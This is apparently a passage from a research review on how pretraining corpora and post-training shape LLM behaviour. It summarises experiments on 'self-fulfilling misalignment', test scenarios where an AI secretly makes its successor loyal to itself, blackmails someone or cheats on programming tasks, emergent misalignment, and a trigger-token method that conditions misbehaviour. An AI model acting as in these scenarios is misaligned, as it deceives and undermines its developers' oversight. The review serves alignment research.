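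This makes it harder to trace the behavior by scoring training examples one at a time. Yang and colleagues scored the data from each stage by how strongly it activated a sycophancy direction in the model. SFT and preference examples had similar average scores in two of the three families, but there were 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were SFT datasets. They inferred that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT. But DPO trains the model on the difference between two replies, so neither the number of examples nor their average score measures how much DPO changes the model.

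## Pretraining from scratch with different writing about AI

Blank and colleagues could rerun the preference stage many times because it is short. Measuring the effect of a change to the pretraining corpus takes far more compute, because it requires training a new base model on each version of the corpus.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from scratch with different writing about AI. The web contains many articles and stories about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them might learn that AIs behave this way, and do the same when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. Tice and colleagues call this "self-fulfilling misalignment", where misalignment means acting against the intentions of the people who build or use the system.

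### An early test with small models

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran a forerunner of this experiment in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using models with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion training tokens. They studied offensive language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the corpus, and the team compared ordinary pretraining, which ignores the ratings, with five methods that use them. Conditional training, which puts a "good" or "bad" tag before each sentence, was the most successful overall. The model still learns from the bad text, but the experimenters start its output with the "good" tag. This lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

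To compare this with later tuning, the team took ordinary checkpoints from 50% and 90% through pretraining and used the ratings only from there on. The training text and its order stayed the same. The score for personal information (lower is better) was 0.0013 with ratings from the start, 0.0018 from halfway and 0.0023 for the last tenth only. A later start also means fewer rated tokens, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the amount of rated text. The program that rated the training text also scored the outputs, and none of the models was later trained into an assistant.

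### Four corpora

Tice and colleagues used much larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters. Pretraining covered 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining added 50 billion tokens of long documents and higher-quality text, including 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions that familiarized every model with the format of the test. The main comparison has four arms:

- **Unfiltered:** the ordinary corpus, with whatever it happens to contain about AI.
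- **Filtered:** the same corpus without most of its text about AI. A keyword filter removed documents with terms such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", and documents that mentioned an AI or robot along with a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". It removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and the team filled the gap by repeating other documents.
- **Misalignment upsampled:** the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents in which an AI chooses a misaligned action. These made up about 1% of each stage, or 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining.
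- **Alignment upsampled:** the unfiltered corpus plus the same amount of synthetic text in which the AI chooses the aligned action.

The test has 4,174 scenarios, each offering a choice between one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make that successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from texts on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and podcasts, other language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind, in forms such as news reports, research papers and film summaries. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

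Each prompt told the model that it was an AI. The team used four wordings and both orders of the options, which makes eight variants of every question. These are the average shares of misaligned choices in the base models:

| Corpus | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment upsampled | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment upsampled | 9% | 6% |

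The two upsampled arms give the cleanest comparison because their synthetic documents match in amount, format and subject, and differ mainly in what the AI does. The arms' results differ by 42 points on the questions with matching documents and 34 points on the held-out questions, so the models learned more than the answers to particular questions.

There is less evidence that writing about misaligned AI does harm. Adding such documents raised the rate of misaligned actions by only 6 points, to 51%, on the matched questions and left it unchanged on the held-out ones. Random guessing would give 50%, so the 51% doesn't show a preference for misaligned actions.

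Guessing could also explain the 14-point drop after filtering. A model that guesses on 80% of the questions and chooses the misaligned action on a quarter of the rest would score 45%. A model with the same preference that guesses on only 24% of the questions would score 31%. The filter also removed a lot of text that doesn't describe AI misbehaving, including technical writing on machine learning and a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. Removing an equal amount of text on an unrelated subject would show how much of the drop comes from removing the writing about AI.

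Tice and colleagues also combined filtering with the alignment documents, completing a two-by-two design. Filtering lowered the rate by 14 points without the alignment documents and by 5 points, from 9% to 4%, with them. Filtering therefore made less difference when the corpus contained many examples of well-behaved AI.

### After identical post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, adapted from Olmo 3's. It used 2.15 million SFT conversations and about 260,000 preference pairs for DPO. With a system prompt describing a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action in 34% of cases and the alignment-upsampled model in 9%. On the held-out questions, the rates were 31% and 7%.

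If P1 is the unfiltered corpus and P2 is the one with alignment documents, the pretraining effect B(P1, T, c) − B(P2, T, c) is about 24 points on the matched questions. This is the strongest causal design among the pretraining experiments discussed so far, because the experimenters chose which text to change and kept the architecture and post-training the same. Itzhak and colleagues' base models also differed in size and architecture, and a comparison of released checkpoints can't show what another corpus would have done.

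The unfiltered model's drop from 45% to 34% is a less reliable measure of the effect of post-training, because the prompt also changed. With only "You are an AI assistant", which is closer to the base model's prompt, the post-trained unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 41% of the time. The alignment-upsampled model did so 12% of the time with that prompt, so the gap between the two models remains large.

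The misalignment-upsampled model started above the unfiltered model but ended well below it, at 21% compared with 34%. Anyone who tested only the base models would have predicted the opposite order. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

Only about 12 points of the alignment-upsampled model's 24-point advantage can be credited to the AI in the documents behaving well instead of badly, because the model trained on documents with the opposite message also had a 13-point advantage (the figures are rounded). The rest may come from something the two upsampled arms share, such as more text about AI facing dilemmas. It may also come from a technical difference, since the unfiltered arm reused a pretrained checkpoint from an earlier project and the upsampled arms saw their data in a different order. An arm with synthetic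 documents on another subject, in the same order as the upsampled arms, would help to separate these explanations.

### Adding the documents late

Tice and colleagues also tested whether the documents have to be there from the beginning. Some models received about 500 million synthetic tokens during midtraining only. Others received the same number after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of earlier training text. These are the percentages of misaligned choices on the matched questions, with the helpful-and-harmless prompt after post-training:

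| Documents about | Model | Throughout | Midtraining only | After midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | Base | 50.8 | 67.2 | 73.5 |
| | Post-trained | 20.9 | 42.3 | 42.6 |
| Aligned AI | Base | 9.2 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| | Post-trained | 9.3 | 13.8 | 9.4 |

The unfiltered model scored 44.7% before post-training and 33.5% after it.

In base models, later documents had a larger effect in both directions. The rates of 67% and 74% are clearly above chance, so these models favored the misaligned action. After post-training, they remained more misaligned than the unfiltered model. Documents about misaligned AI therefore lowered the final misalignment rate when they appeared throughout training and raised it when they appeared only near the end. Claims about their effect have to specify when in training they appear.

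Documents about aligned AI worked about as well when added after midtraining as when included throughout, and adding them late took a tenth as much synthetic text. Without a system prompt, the difference was slightly larger, at 15% compared with 13%. Korbak and colleagues found a clear advantage in starting early, but doing so also gave their model more feedback, while Tice and colleagues' late start concentrated the documents just before post-training. It is unclear why adding the documents only in midtraining worked least well.

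The late version is also cheaper because it trains an existing base model on 1 billion extra tokens instead of training a new one on 550 billion, so more laboratories could afford to repeat it. But it can't show what a model learns when such documents appear throughout pretraining.

### Limits of the four-arm experiment

The alignment documents describe situations very similar to those in the test. The held-out questions guard against memorized answers, but the same language model wrote them in the same format and on similar subjects. Tice and colleagues also tried adding about 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind and reliable AI, which worked much less well than the scenario-based documents. They suggest that similarity to the test may be the main reason for the difference, though the stories also contain a lot of plot and scenery. The scenario documents had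 little effect on broad personality traits such as extraversion.

Choosing between two written options is also a weak test of how a model would act. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action in under 1% of cases with the helpful-and-harmless prompt and in 99% when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This shows that the options are easy to tell apart, but also that a model can recognize the approved answer and give or withhold it depending on the prompt. The 6.9B models weren't capable enough to be tested on multi-step tasks with tools.

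The post-training was modest, with no RL and with safety examples that mostly concerned harmful requests from users, not an AI that deceives its developers or resists control. In a rough comparison using the same prompt and questions, Ai2's released 7B assistants, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time, close to the alignment-upsampled model's 9%. A 7B model can therefore reach a low rate without this set of documents, but because the assistants' pretraining also differs, the comparison doesn't show that better post-training alone would have closed the gap.

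The team trained the models further to test how long the effects last. After about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, the models mostly kept the rates they had at the end of post-training. But when the team tuned them on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, and no corpus consistently protected against this. Broad misalignment after narrow training is known as emergent misalignment.

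The experiment also doesn't compare the effects of the same content in pretraining and post-training. Every arm had the same SFT and DPO data, and none received the aligned scenarios as SFT conversations. Such a comparison would need to match the amount of training carefully. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compared synthetic documents with question-and-answer pairs of similar content about compassion. Instruction tuning trained the model only on the answers, so the model given the pairs learned from about 0.19 million relevant tokens, while the model given the documents learned from 5.12 million. A difference between the two models could therefore come from the amount of training as well as its form.

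Tice and colleagues trained each arm only once, so their error bars measure variation between the eight prompts, not between training runs. In the jailbreak experiment described earlier, base models trained with the same recipe had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If the noise here were similar, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. Chance could then easily explain the 6-point rise from misalignment documents, but not a 24-point gap. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different models and tests.

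Each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, or roughly $35,000 at the price the team assumed. Repeating all four arms would cost about $140,000. That is a small expense for a large developer, but pretraining a frontier model one more time would cost far more.

### Follow-ups in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported testing the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one version was trained on about 340 million tokens about aligned AI, another was trained on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third skipped this step. All three then received SFT and RL on math, programming and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

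On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. But on five of seven chat tests, the versions trained on writing about aligned AI and about misaligned AI scored about the same. On the other two, the aligned version behaved better in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, and the misaligned version did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The three versions' averages did not differ significantly on tests in which the model acted as an agent, including programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating.

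Training on either set of documents gave chat scores at least as high as training on neither. This resembles the result for Tice and colleagues' model that was trained on text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining. OpenAI suggests that any text on the subject may make alignment more salient to the model. A version trained on unrelated documents would be a useful check. The experiment added the documents late and in a modest amount, so it isn't a direct replication of the four-arm experiment.

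*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used an invented setting to reduce the influence of what models had already read. In this setting, a model assigns ships to trade routes, either to follow a charter's rules or to maximize profit. The team continued training the base model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about either charter-following or profit-maximizing dispatchers. After general instruction tuning, the team trained both versions on 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice.

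When the two motives later conflicted, the charter version followed the charter in 90% of cases and the profit version chose profit in 92%. The earlier documents had determined which motive each model learned from identical tuning data. But replacing 164 of the tuning examples (2%) with ones that favored the opposite motive lowered these rates to 13% and 46%. In conversation, the charter version still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking only about its values would not have revealed the change in its decisions.

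Baines and colleagues also tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven rules. Documents about the whole charter raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. The gain shrank when the documents described these two rules without showing models following them. This fits the weak results from Tice and colleagues' fiction. In both cases, documents worked better the more closely they resembled the tested behavior.

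Several of Tice's team also worked on *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), which used documents to limit what a model learns from bad tuning data. The team added a new token to a 120B model's vocabulary and midtrained the model on documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave when this token is present but behave normally otherwise. They then tuned the model on harmful advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave risky advice in 21% of cases. The figure was 49% for a model that had the same wording in its tuning prompts but had not been trained on the documents, so the wording alone does not explain the lower rate.

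The benefit did not carry over reliably to 30B and 550B models from the same family. Even without the token, prompts similar to those used in tuning could bring back the bad behavior. Telling the model during tuning that it was supposed to give harmful advice reduced such advice even more, with no special midtraining.

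## Dividing a behavior into shares

There is usually no single right way to divide a behavior between pretraining and post-training. Without one, percentages such as "70% pretraining, 30% post-training" are not well defined, even after an experiment that varies both the corpus and the post-training.

### When the effects add

Suppose that an experimenter has measured a behavior in four models. These rates are invented:

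| | No post-training | Post-training T |
|---|---|---|
| Base P2 | 10% | 20% |
| Base P1 | 40% | 60% |

The rate is 50 points higher in P1's released version than in P2's base model. To divide those 50 points, the experimenter changes one factor at a time, in either order. Changing the corpus first attributes 30 points to pretraining (from 10% to 40%) and 20 to post-training (from 40% to 60%). Adding the post-training first attributes 10 points to post-training (from 10% to 20%) and 40 to pretraining (from 20% to 60%). Pretraining's share is therefore 60% or 80%, depending on the order. The order is only an accounting choice, since every real model is pretrained first.

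In the notation introduced earlier, with the prompt left out, the two candidates for pretraining's part are

- corpus first: B(P1, none) − B(P2, none)
- post-training first: B(P1, T) − B(P2, T)

The difference between them is the interaction, here 40 − 30 = 10 points. The two ways of accounting agree only if the interaction is zero, in which case the rate is the sum of a pretraining term and a post-training term, B(P, T) = f(P) + g(T). Otherwise, the shares depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

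### The choice of scale

Whether the effects add also depends on the scale. In the table, post-training raises the rate by 10 percentage points in P2 and by 20 in P1. But it multiplies the odds by 2.25 in both models, from 1/9 to 1/4 in P2 and from 2/3 to 3/2 in P1. On the log-odds scale, post-training therefore adds ln 2.25 ≈ 0.81 in either model, and the interaction is zero. The change of corpus adds ln 6 ≈ 1.79, so its share is 69% and the share of post-training is 31%, whichever change is counted first.

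The same four rates thus have unique shares in log-odds but not in percentage points. Neither scale is correct in general. Percentage points suit questions about how many users will encounter the behavior, because a 20-point rise affects twice as many replies as a 10-point rise. Log-odds are closer to how a model computes probabilities. An experimenter who tries several scales and reports the one without an interaction has a convenient description but still needs a reason for choosing that scale.

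Changing the scale cannot remove every interaction. If post-training raises a behavior's rate in one model and lowers it in another, the effects do not add on any scale that preserves the order of the rates, because the changes still go in opposite directions.

### Shares in the alignment-pretraining experiment

The main results of Tice and colleagues, who pretrained models on corpora that differed in their writing about AI, illustrate the calculation. The rate of misaligned choices was 45% for the unfiltered base model and 9% for the base model trained with alignment documents. After post-training, the rates were 34% and 9%. Changing the corpus first attributes the whole 36-point reduction to pretraining and none to post-training. Adding post-training first attributes 11 points to post-training and 25 to pretraining.

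A common compromise is to average each factor's contribution over all possible orders. The result is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. It gives pretraining (36 + 25)/2 = 30.5 points and post-training (0 + 11)/2 = 5.5, or 85% and 15%. These shares always add up to the total, because the rule splits the interaction of 11 points equally between the two factors. That equal split is a convention about fairness and doesn't correspond to anything in the models. Post-training changed one model in the experiment by 11 points and left the other unchanged, so neither changed by 5.5.

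As noted earlier, the headline figures mix prompts. The table below instead uses the post-trained models' rates with "You are an AI assistant", the closest match to the base models' prompt. It also gives the averaged shares of the change from the unfiltered base model to each post-trained model:

| Corpus | Base | Post-trained | Interaction | Pretraining share | Post-training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
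| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | – | – | – |
| Alignment upsampled | 9.2% | 12.4% | +6.9 | 99% | 1% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | +4.2 | 88% | 12% |
| Misalignment upsampled | 50.8% | 26.8% | −20.3 | 23% | 77% |

With the alignment documents, post-training's share falls from 15% to 1% when the prompts match more closely. A share near zero can come from two opposite effects. Here, post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate by 3.7 points and raised the other model's by 3.2, and these changes nearly cancel when averaged. Changes this small could be noise, because each corpus had only one training run. In log-odds, post-training's share is −5%, so its sign depends on the scale. On the held-out questions, the share is also about −5% in percentage points.

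The misalignment documents are a more extreme case, because they raised the rate by 6.1 points in the base model but lowered it by 14.2 points after post-training. The average is a reduction of about 4 points, which is not close to the effect in either model. The interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, is 20.3 points and exceeds the total change of 17.9.

Even these prompts don't match exactly. The base models received plain text ending with an opening bracket for the answer letter, while the post-trained models received a system prompt and a chat message. Some of what is attributed to post-training in the table may therefore be an effect of this difference in format.

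### Why a pretraining share needs a second corpus

All the shares in the table start from the same base model, and all the models had the same post-training, but pretraining's share ranges from 23% to 99% depending on which corpus replaced the unfiltered one. An experimenter can leave out post-training but not pretraining, so a "pretraining share" is always the share due to replacing one corpus with another. A different pair of corpora will usually give a different number.

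Using an untrained network as the zero point would avoid the second corpus, but the resulting shares would be nearly meaningless. Suppose that an untrained network never shows the behavior, with or without post-training. If the rate is a in the base model and b in the released model, averaging over both orders gives

- pretraining: (a + b)/2
- post-training: (b − a)/2

Post-training could then never receive more than half the credit. If the base model never showed the behavior either, a would be zero and the split would be 50–50. Pretraining would get half the credit even for a catchphrase that a developer wrote into the SFT data, because a model has to learn language before it can learn a catchphrase.

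### Lewontin's argument about heredity and environment

Geneticists have argued over the same kind of division for decades. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), Richard Lewontin objected to dividing human traits between genes and environment. When two bricklayers build a wall together, he argued, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But when one man only prepares the mortar and his partner does all the laying, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick is an absurd way to divide the credit. He thought it even more absurd to split a person's height into inches due to genes and inches due to environment.

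Researchers usually respond by dividing the variation in a population instead of the trait of one individual. The standard method, analysis of variance, writes an individual's difference from the population average as

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Here Y is the individual's trait, μ the population average, G the average for people with the same genes, E the average for people in the same environment, GE the interaction, and e the remaining error. Lewontin called this a "local analysis" because G and E are averages over whichever genes and environments happen to be common in the population.

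In the invented table at the start of this section, the choice of base model accounts for 83% of the variance in rates and the post-training for 15%, if the four models are equally common. If 95% of models use P1 and half of the models still have the post-training, the figures change to 38% and 62%. No model's behavior has changed, and the base model explains less of the variation only because most models now share one. Commercial models may be in a similar position, since developers probably train on much of the same web text. A survey of released models could then find that pretraining explains little of the variation in some behavior, even if a very different corpus would change it drastically.

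The same set of genes and environments can yield different shares depending on which population the analysis assumes. *Diversity and its causes*, a review of Lewontin's work, lists as options a uniform mix, a mix chosen to suit the researcher's interests, and the mix that history has produced.

Lewontin mainly warned against using such shares to plan interventions. Even when differences in a trait are entirely genetic in one population, a simple change of environment can transform the trait. Similarly, if existing models differed in a behavior only according to their base model, a new post-training recipe might still remove the behavior from all of them.

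He proposed studying the "norm of reaction" instead, a table that lists the trait for every combination of genes and environment. For language models, the equivalent is B(P, T, c) for a range of corpora, recipes and prompts. His argument is less discouraging here than in human genetics, because experimenters can deliberately fill in parts of this table, as in the factorial designs. They can also measure the interaction to check whether a behavior is one of the exceptions, like the wall built by two bricklayers. The main limit is the cost of adding corpora.

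Later authors extended and refined the critique. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, agrees that it makes no sense to credit one factor in an individual case, but allows that one factor may be responsible for more of the variation in a population. Like Lewontin, he thinks analysis of variance is the wrong tool for measuring this. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's own examples for blurring the difference between an effect and a measurable factor. The same distinction applies to models, where the base-model effect between OLMo and T5, for example, is a difference in scores, not a measured property of either model's pretraining.

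### Adding a tuning shift to a larger model

Some researchers have nevertheless tried to separate the stages by addition. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, add the change that tuning makes in a small model to a large base model. For each possible next token y, their method, emulated fine-tuning, computes

log p(y) = log p_large base(y) + [log p_small tuned(y) − log p_small base(y)] − log Z

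The term in brackets is the "behavior delta", and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Next token | Small base | Small tuned | Large base | Emulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His birth year | 60% | 2% | 60% | 2% |
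| The correct city | 20% | 49% | 36% | 88% |
| A wrong city | 20% | 49% | 4% | 10% |

The small tuned model has learned to answer with a place but can't identify the correct one. The large base model can identify it but would often give the year instead. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the small model's ratios (tuned probability divided by base probability) produces the correct place.

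Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon families, using 256 prompts from each of two datasets and GPT-4 as the judge. Combining a large base model with a small model's tuning shift closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned model. Combining a small base model with a large model's shift mostly improved helpfulness. They conclude that larger-scale pretraining mainly adds knowledge, while larger-scale tuning mainly makes replies more helpful.

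The formula alone doesn't show that the stages are separable. If the large and small models are the same size, the two base terms cancel and leave the tuned model, which would happen with any pair of models, however they were trained. The method also assumes that tuning would shift the log-probabilities by the same amount in a different base model, meaning that the stages don't interact on that scale. This assumption can be tested, and the results suggest that it is a useful approximation within a model family. The missing 30% could come from an interaction, from differences in how developers tuned the two sizes, or from the method's shortcut of rescaling probabilities one token at a time instead of over whole replies.

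Even an exact result would not justify saying a behavior is "70% pretraining". The 70% is the part of an accuracy gain that the emulation reproduces, and the experiment varied the models' size, not the contents of their corpora. The tuning shift also depends on the small base model, since the same tuning would produce a smaller shift if that model already answered questions well.

Pretraining and SFT can interact in their effects on a model's scores even when their contributions to its weights simply add. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) shows this theoretically for a very simple transformer that infers the weights of a linear regression from examples in its prompt. After SFT, the transformer's main weight matrix is a sum of two terms. One comes from the SFT examples and acts only on the input directions that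 those examples cover. The other comes from pretraining and acts on all remaining directions. But how much SFT improves accuracy depends on what pretraining left out. Examples that are hard for the pretrained model help most, and a large SFT set that overlaps with the pretraining data can do harm.

### Dividing the loss of variety in OLMo 2

Another additive account follows one model through its training stages. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures how narrow a model's outputs are using the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. A branching factor of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. On a story-writing task, SFT lowered the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. For the 13B model, SFT lowered it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

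SFT's share of the narrowing depends on what these percentages are measured against. If both are relative to the base model, SFT's share is 67% at 7B and 37% at 13B. If each is relative to the previous checkpoint, it is 78% at 7B and 41% at 13B. In a separate pipeline, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 during SFT and then to 2.17 after DPO, which gives SFT about 90%. So no one stage always accounts for most of the narrowing, even among models from the same family.

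The shares within each model add up to 100% because the measurements follow a single path, from the base model through SFT to DPO, and changes along a path always sum to the total, whether or not the stages interact. DPO's share measures its effect on a model that SFT had already narrowed. We can't calculate the interaction between SFT and DPO without a model that had DPO but no SFT. The effects of stage order in other models give reason to expect an interaction.

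*LLM Probability Concentration* also compares post-training with model size, model generation and prompt complexity in the Llama families. For each factor, it averages the branching factor over all the other conditions, takes the average absolute difference between the factor's levels, and divides that by the sum of these differences for all four factors. Post-training's share reaches or approaches 80% on every task. Post-training is clearly the largest influence among the conditions tested, but its exact share depends on which sizes, generations and prompts are compared. The formula also ignores interactions. If a behavior appeared only in particular pairings of base model and post-training recipe, and both main effects were zero, both factors would get a share of zero.

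### Claims that don't require shares

Researchers can report the difference between two specified models without assuming that the effects of pretraining and post-training are additive. For example, adding alignment documents to the corpus lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 28.6 percentage points in models with the same post-training when prompted with "You are an AI assistant". This statement includes both corpora, the recipe, the prompt and the scale, so another team could test it.

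When all four cells are available, experimenters can report a range for each factor's effect instead of an average. In the same experiment, changing the corpus lowered the rate by 28.6 to 35.5 points, while post-training changed it by between −3.7 and +3.2 points. These ranges show the interaction between the two factors, which the 99% share hides. With these corpora and this recipe, changing the corpus mattered far more than post-training, regardless of which factor is counted first. The ranking is the same in log-odds.

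One can also ask what would have happened without a particular stage. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) develops efficient ways to estimate such counterfactual effects while accounting for training details such as the learning-rate schedule. The effects of different stages need not sum to the behavior's total rate. If a behavior has a rate of 30% and requires both a certain set of documents in the corpus and a certain preference dataset, removing either one lowers the rate by 30 points, so the two effects sum to 60 points.

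Dividing a behavior by its aspects is sometimes more informative than dividing it by percentages. For example, in several lineages Huang and Cai studied, models already yielded to users before post-training, but the pattern of which questions they yielded on formed mostly during post-training. For a developer who wants to change one of these aspects, the useful number is how much a specific change to the corpus or recipe affects that aspect in the model they plan to release.

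## From open models to frontier models

Most experiments described so far used base models that anyone can download, usually with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The public can't obtain the base versions of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, although OpenAI has let a few researchers use GPT-4-Base. Researchers who apply attribution results to those models therefore have to extrapolate from smaller or more open ones.

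### Which base models are public

The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes base weights alongside the post-trained models for both sizes of its V4 family. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, includes a base version in its *Kimi-K2* collection, but in early 2026 its collection for the next release, *Kimi K2.5*, contained a single model and no base version. In July 2026, the company released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* page lists the size of the model's training data and how it was collected as undisclosed.

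Meta and Mistral released the base versions of the Llama and Mistral models used in earlier experiments. Alibaba has released many Qwen base models, but not always the largest. When Moonshot AI compared Kimi K2's base model with others, it used the older Qwen2.5-72B because the base version of Qwen3-235B was not public, according to *Kimi K2 Base*.

A few smaller families offer checkpoints from several stages of training. This table compares them with some of the largest public base models:

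| Model | Parameters | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Base and post-trained |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | Base, two instruct versions, one reasoning model |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | Two from pretraining, one lightly post-trained |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Every main stage, with data and code |
| Apertus | 8 billion | Several from pretraining, SFT, released |
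| K2-Horizon | 3.7 billion | Dozens from training |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | Base, midtraining, SFT, preference stage, released |

The models differ less in training compute than in parameter count because the three largest are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. A common estimate of pretraining compute is 6 × (parameters used per token) × (training tokens). DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives about 10²⁵ operations, roughly nine times as many as Olmo 3 32B. Trinity Large, with 13 billion parameters per token and 17 trillion tokens, took slightly more compute than Olmo 3 32B.

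### Base models without instruction data

Olmo 3's base model was trained on instruction data during midtraining, which is apparently common. *Trinity Large*, Arcee AI's announcement of its Trinity model, states that most "base" releases contain some instruction data. Arcee therefore released two base checkpoints from the same run. Trinity-Large-Base completed all 17 trillion tokens of pretraining. Arcee saved TrueBase at 10 trillion tokens, before annealing (the gradual reduction of the learning rate near the end of training). Its model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, lists its instruction data as "None".

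A corpus without instruction data can still contain text written by language models. Arcee's data partner generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Trinity Large by rephrasing existing text. Only 7 trillion tokens of training came after the TrueBase checkpoint, so if the run used all of the synthetic text, TrueBase was trained on more than 1 trillion tokens of it. If assistants did the rephrasing, some of their habits may have entered the corpus. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* therefore overstates the case when it calls TrueBase "unspoiled".

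Comparing TrueBase with Trinity-Large-Base also doesn't isolate the effect of instruction data, because the later checkpoint was trained on 7 trillion more tokens, went through annealing and, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, was trained on longer contexts.

Arcee reports MMLU scores of 78% for TrueBase and 87% for Trinity-Large-Preview, the lightly post-trained version. Even if the test settings were identical, the nine-point gap would include whatever the last 7 trillion tokens of pretraining contributed, as well as the effect of post-training. Trinity-Large-Base is therefore the better baseline for studying post-training, while TrueBase is useful for studying what happens before it.

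### How frontier training complicates the designs

Post-training of large models may not follow a single chain of stages. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten specialist models, each trained with SFT and RL for an area such as math, coding or instruction following. DeepSeek then combined them through on-policy distillation, in which one student model writes answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on those answers.

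DeepSeek's public collection includes the base and final models but not the specialists. Outsiders can therefore measure the total effect of post-training but can't test its stages separately. If the final model flatters users, outsiders can't check whether the instruction-following specialist already did so or whether the flattery appeared during distillation.

DeepSeek's RL also makes it harder to cross base models with recipes. For tasks whose answers a program can't easily check, the model being trained scores replies against written criteria, and RL improves both its scoring and its answers. Its scores probably depend partly on pretraining. Two base models trained with the same recipe could therefore receive different rewards for the same reply, so part of the recipe would vary with the base model.

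Numerical precision can also change between the base and released models. During post-training, DeepSeek trained many of V4's weights to work in a 4-bit format, and NVIDIA's page describes similar training for Kimi K3 from SFT onward. Comparing such a model with its base therefore also captures any effect of the lower precision. Experimenters could roughly estimate this effect by converting the base model's weights to the same format and retesting the model.

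Results can also change with model size, as they did in De Marez and colleagues' sycophancy tests and O'Brien and colleagues' midtraining experiments. The Trinity family could help researchers study such changes. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe models with 6, 26 and 400 billion parameters. They used the smaller two to validate the training recipe for the largest. Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* lists a pre-annealing checkpoint for the 26-billion-parameter model too. But the two smaller models were trained on 10 trillion tokens with less advanced data selection, so differences between the three wouldn't come from size alone.

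The amount of RL is another source of uncertainty. Extending the RL run changed Olmo 3's safety score considerably, and a developer that uses much more RL could see larger changes or changes in a different direction.

### A gap that grew across generations

There is some evidence that the effects of post-training have grown. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata et al., 2026) compares how well base and post-trained models predict people's behavior in psychology experiments. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. Each transcript includes the instructions, the tasks and one person's responses. In one experiment, participants pressed one key if the letters they saw spelled a real word, such as "seaplane", and another if they didn't.

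The experimenters give the model the transcript and record the probability it assigns to each response the person made. The score is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so a lower score means better prediction. For each experiment, Binz and colleagues calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the post-trained and base models' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive d means the post-trained model predicted people less well.

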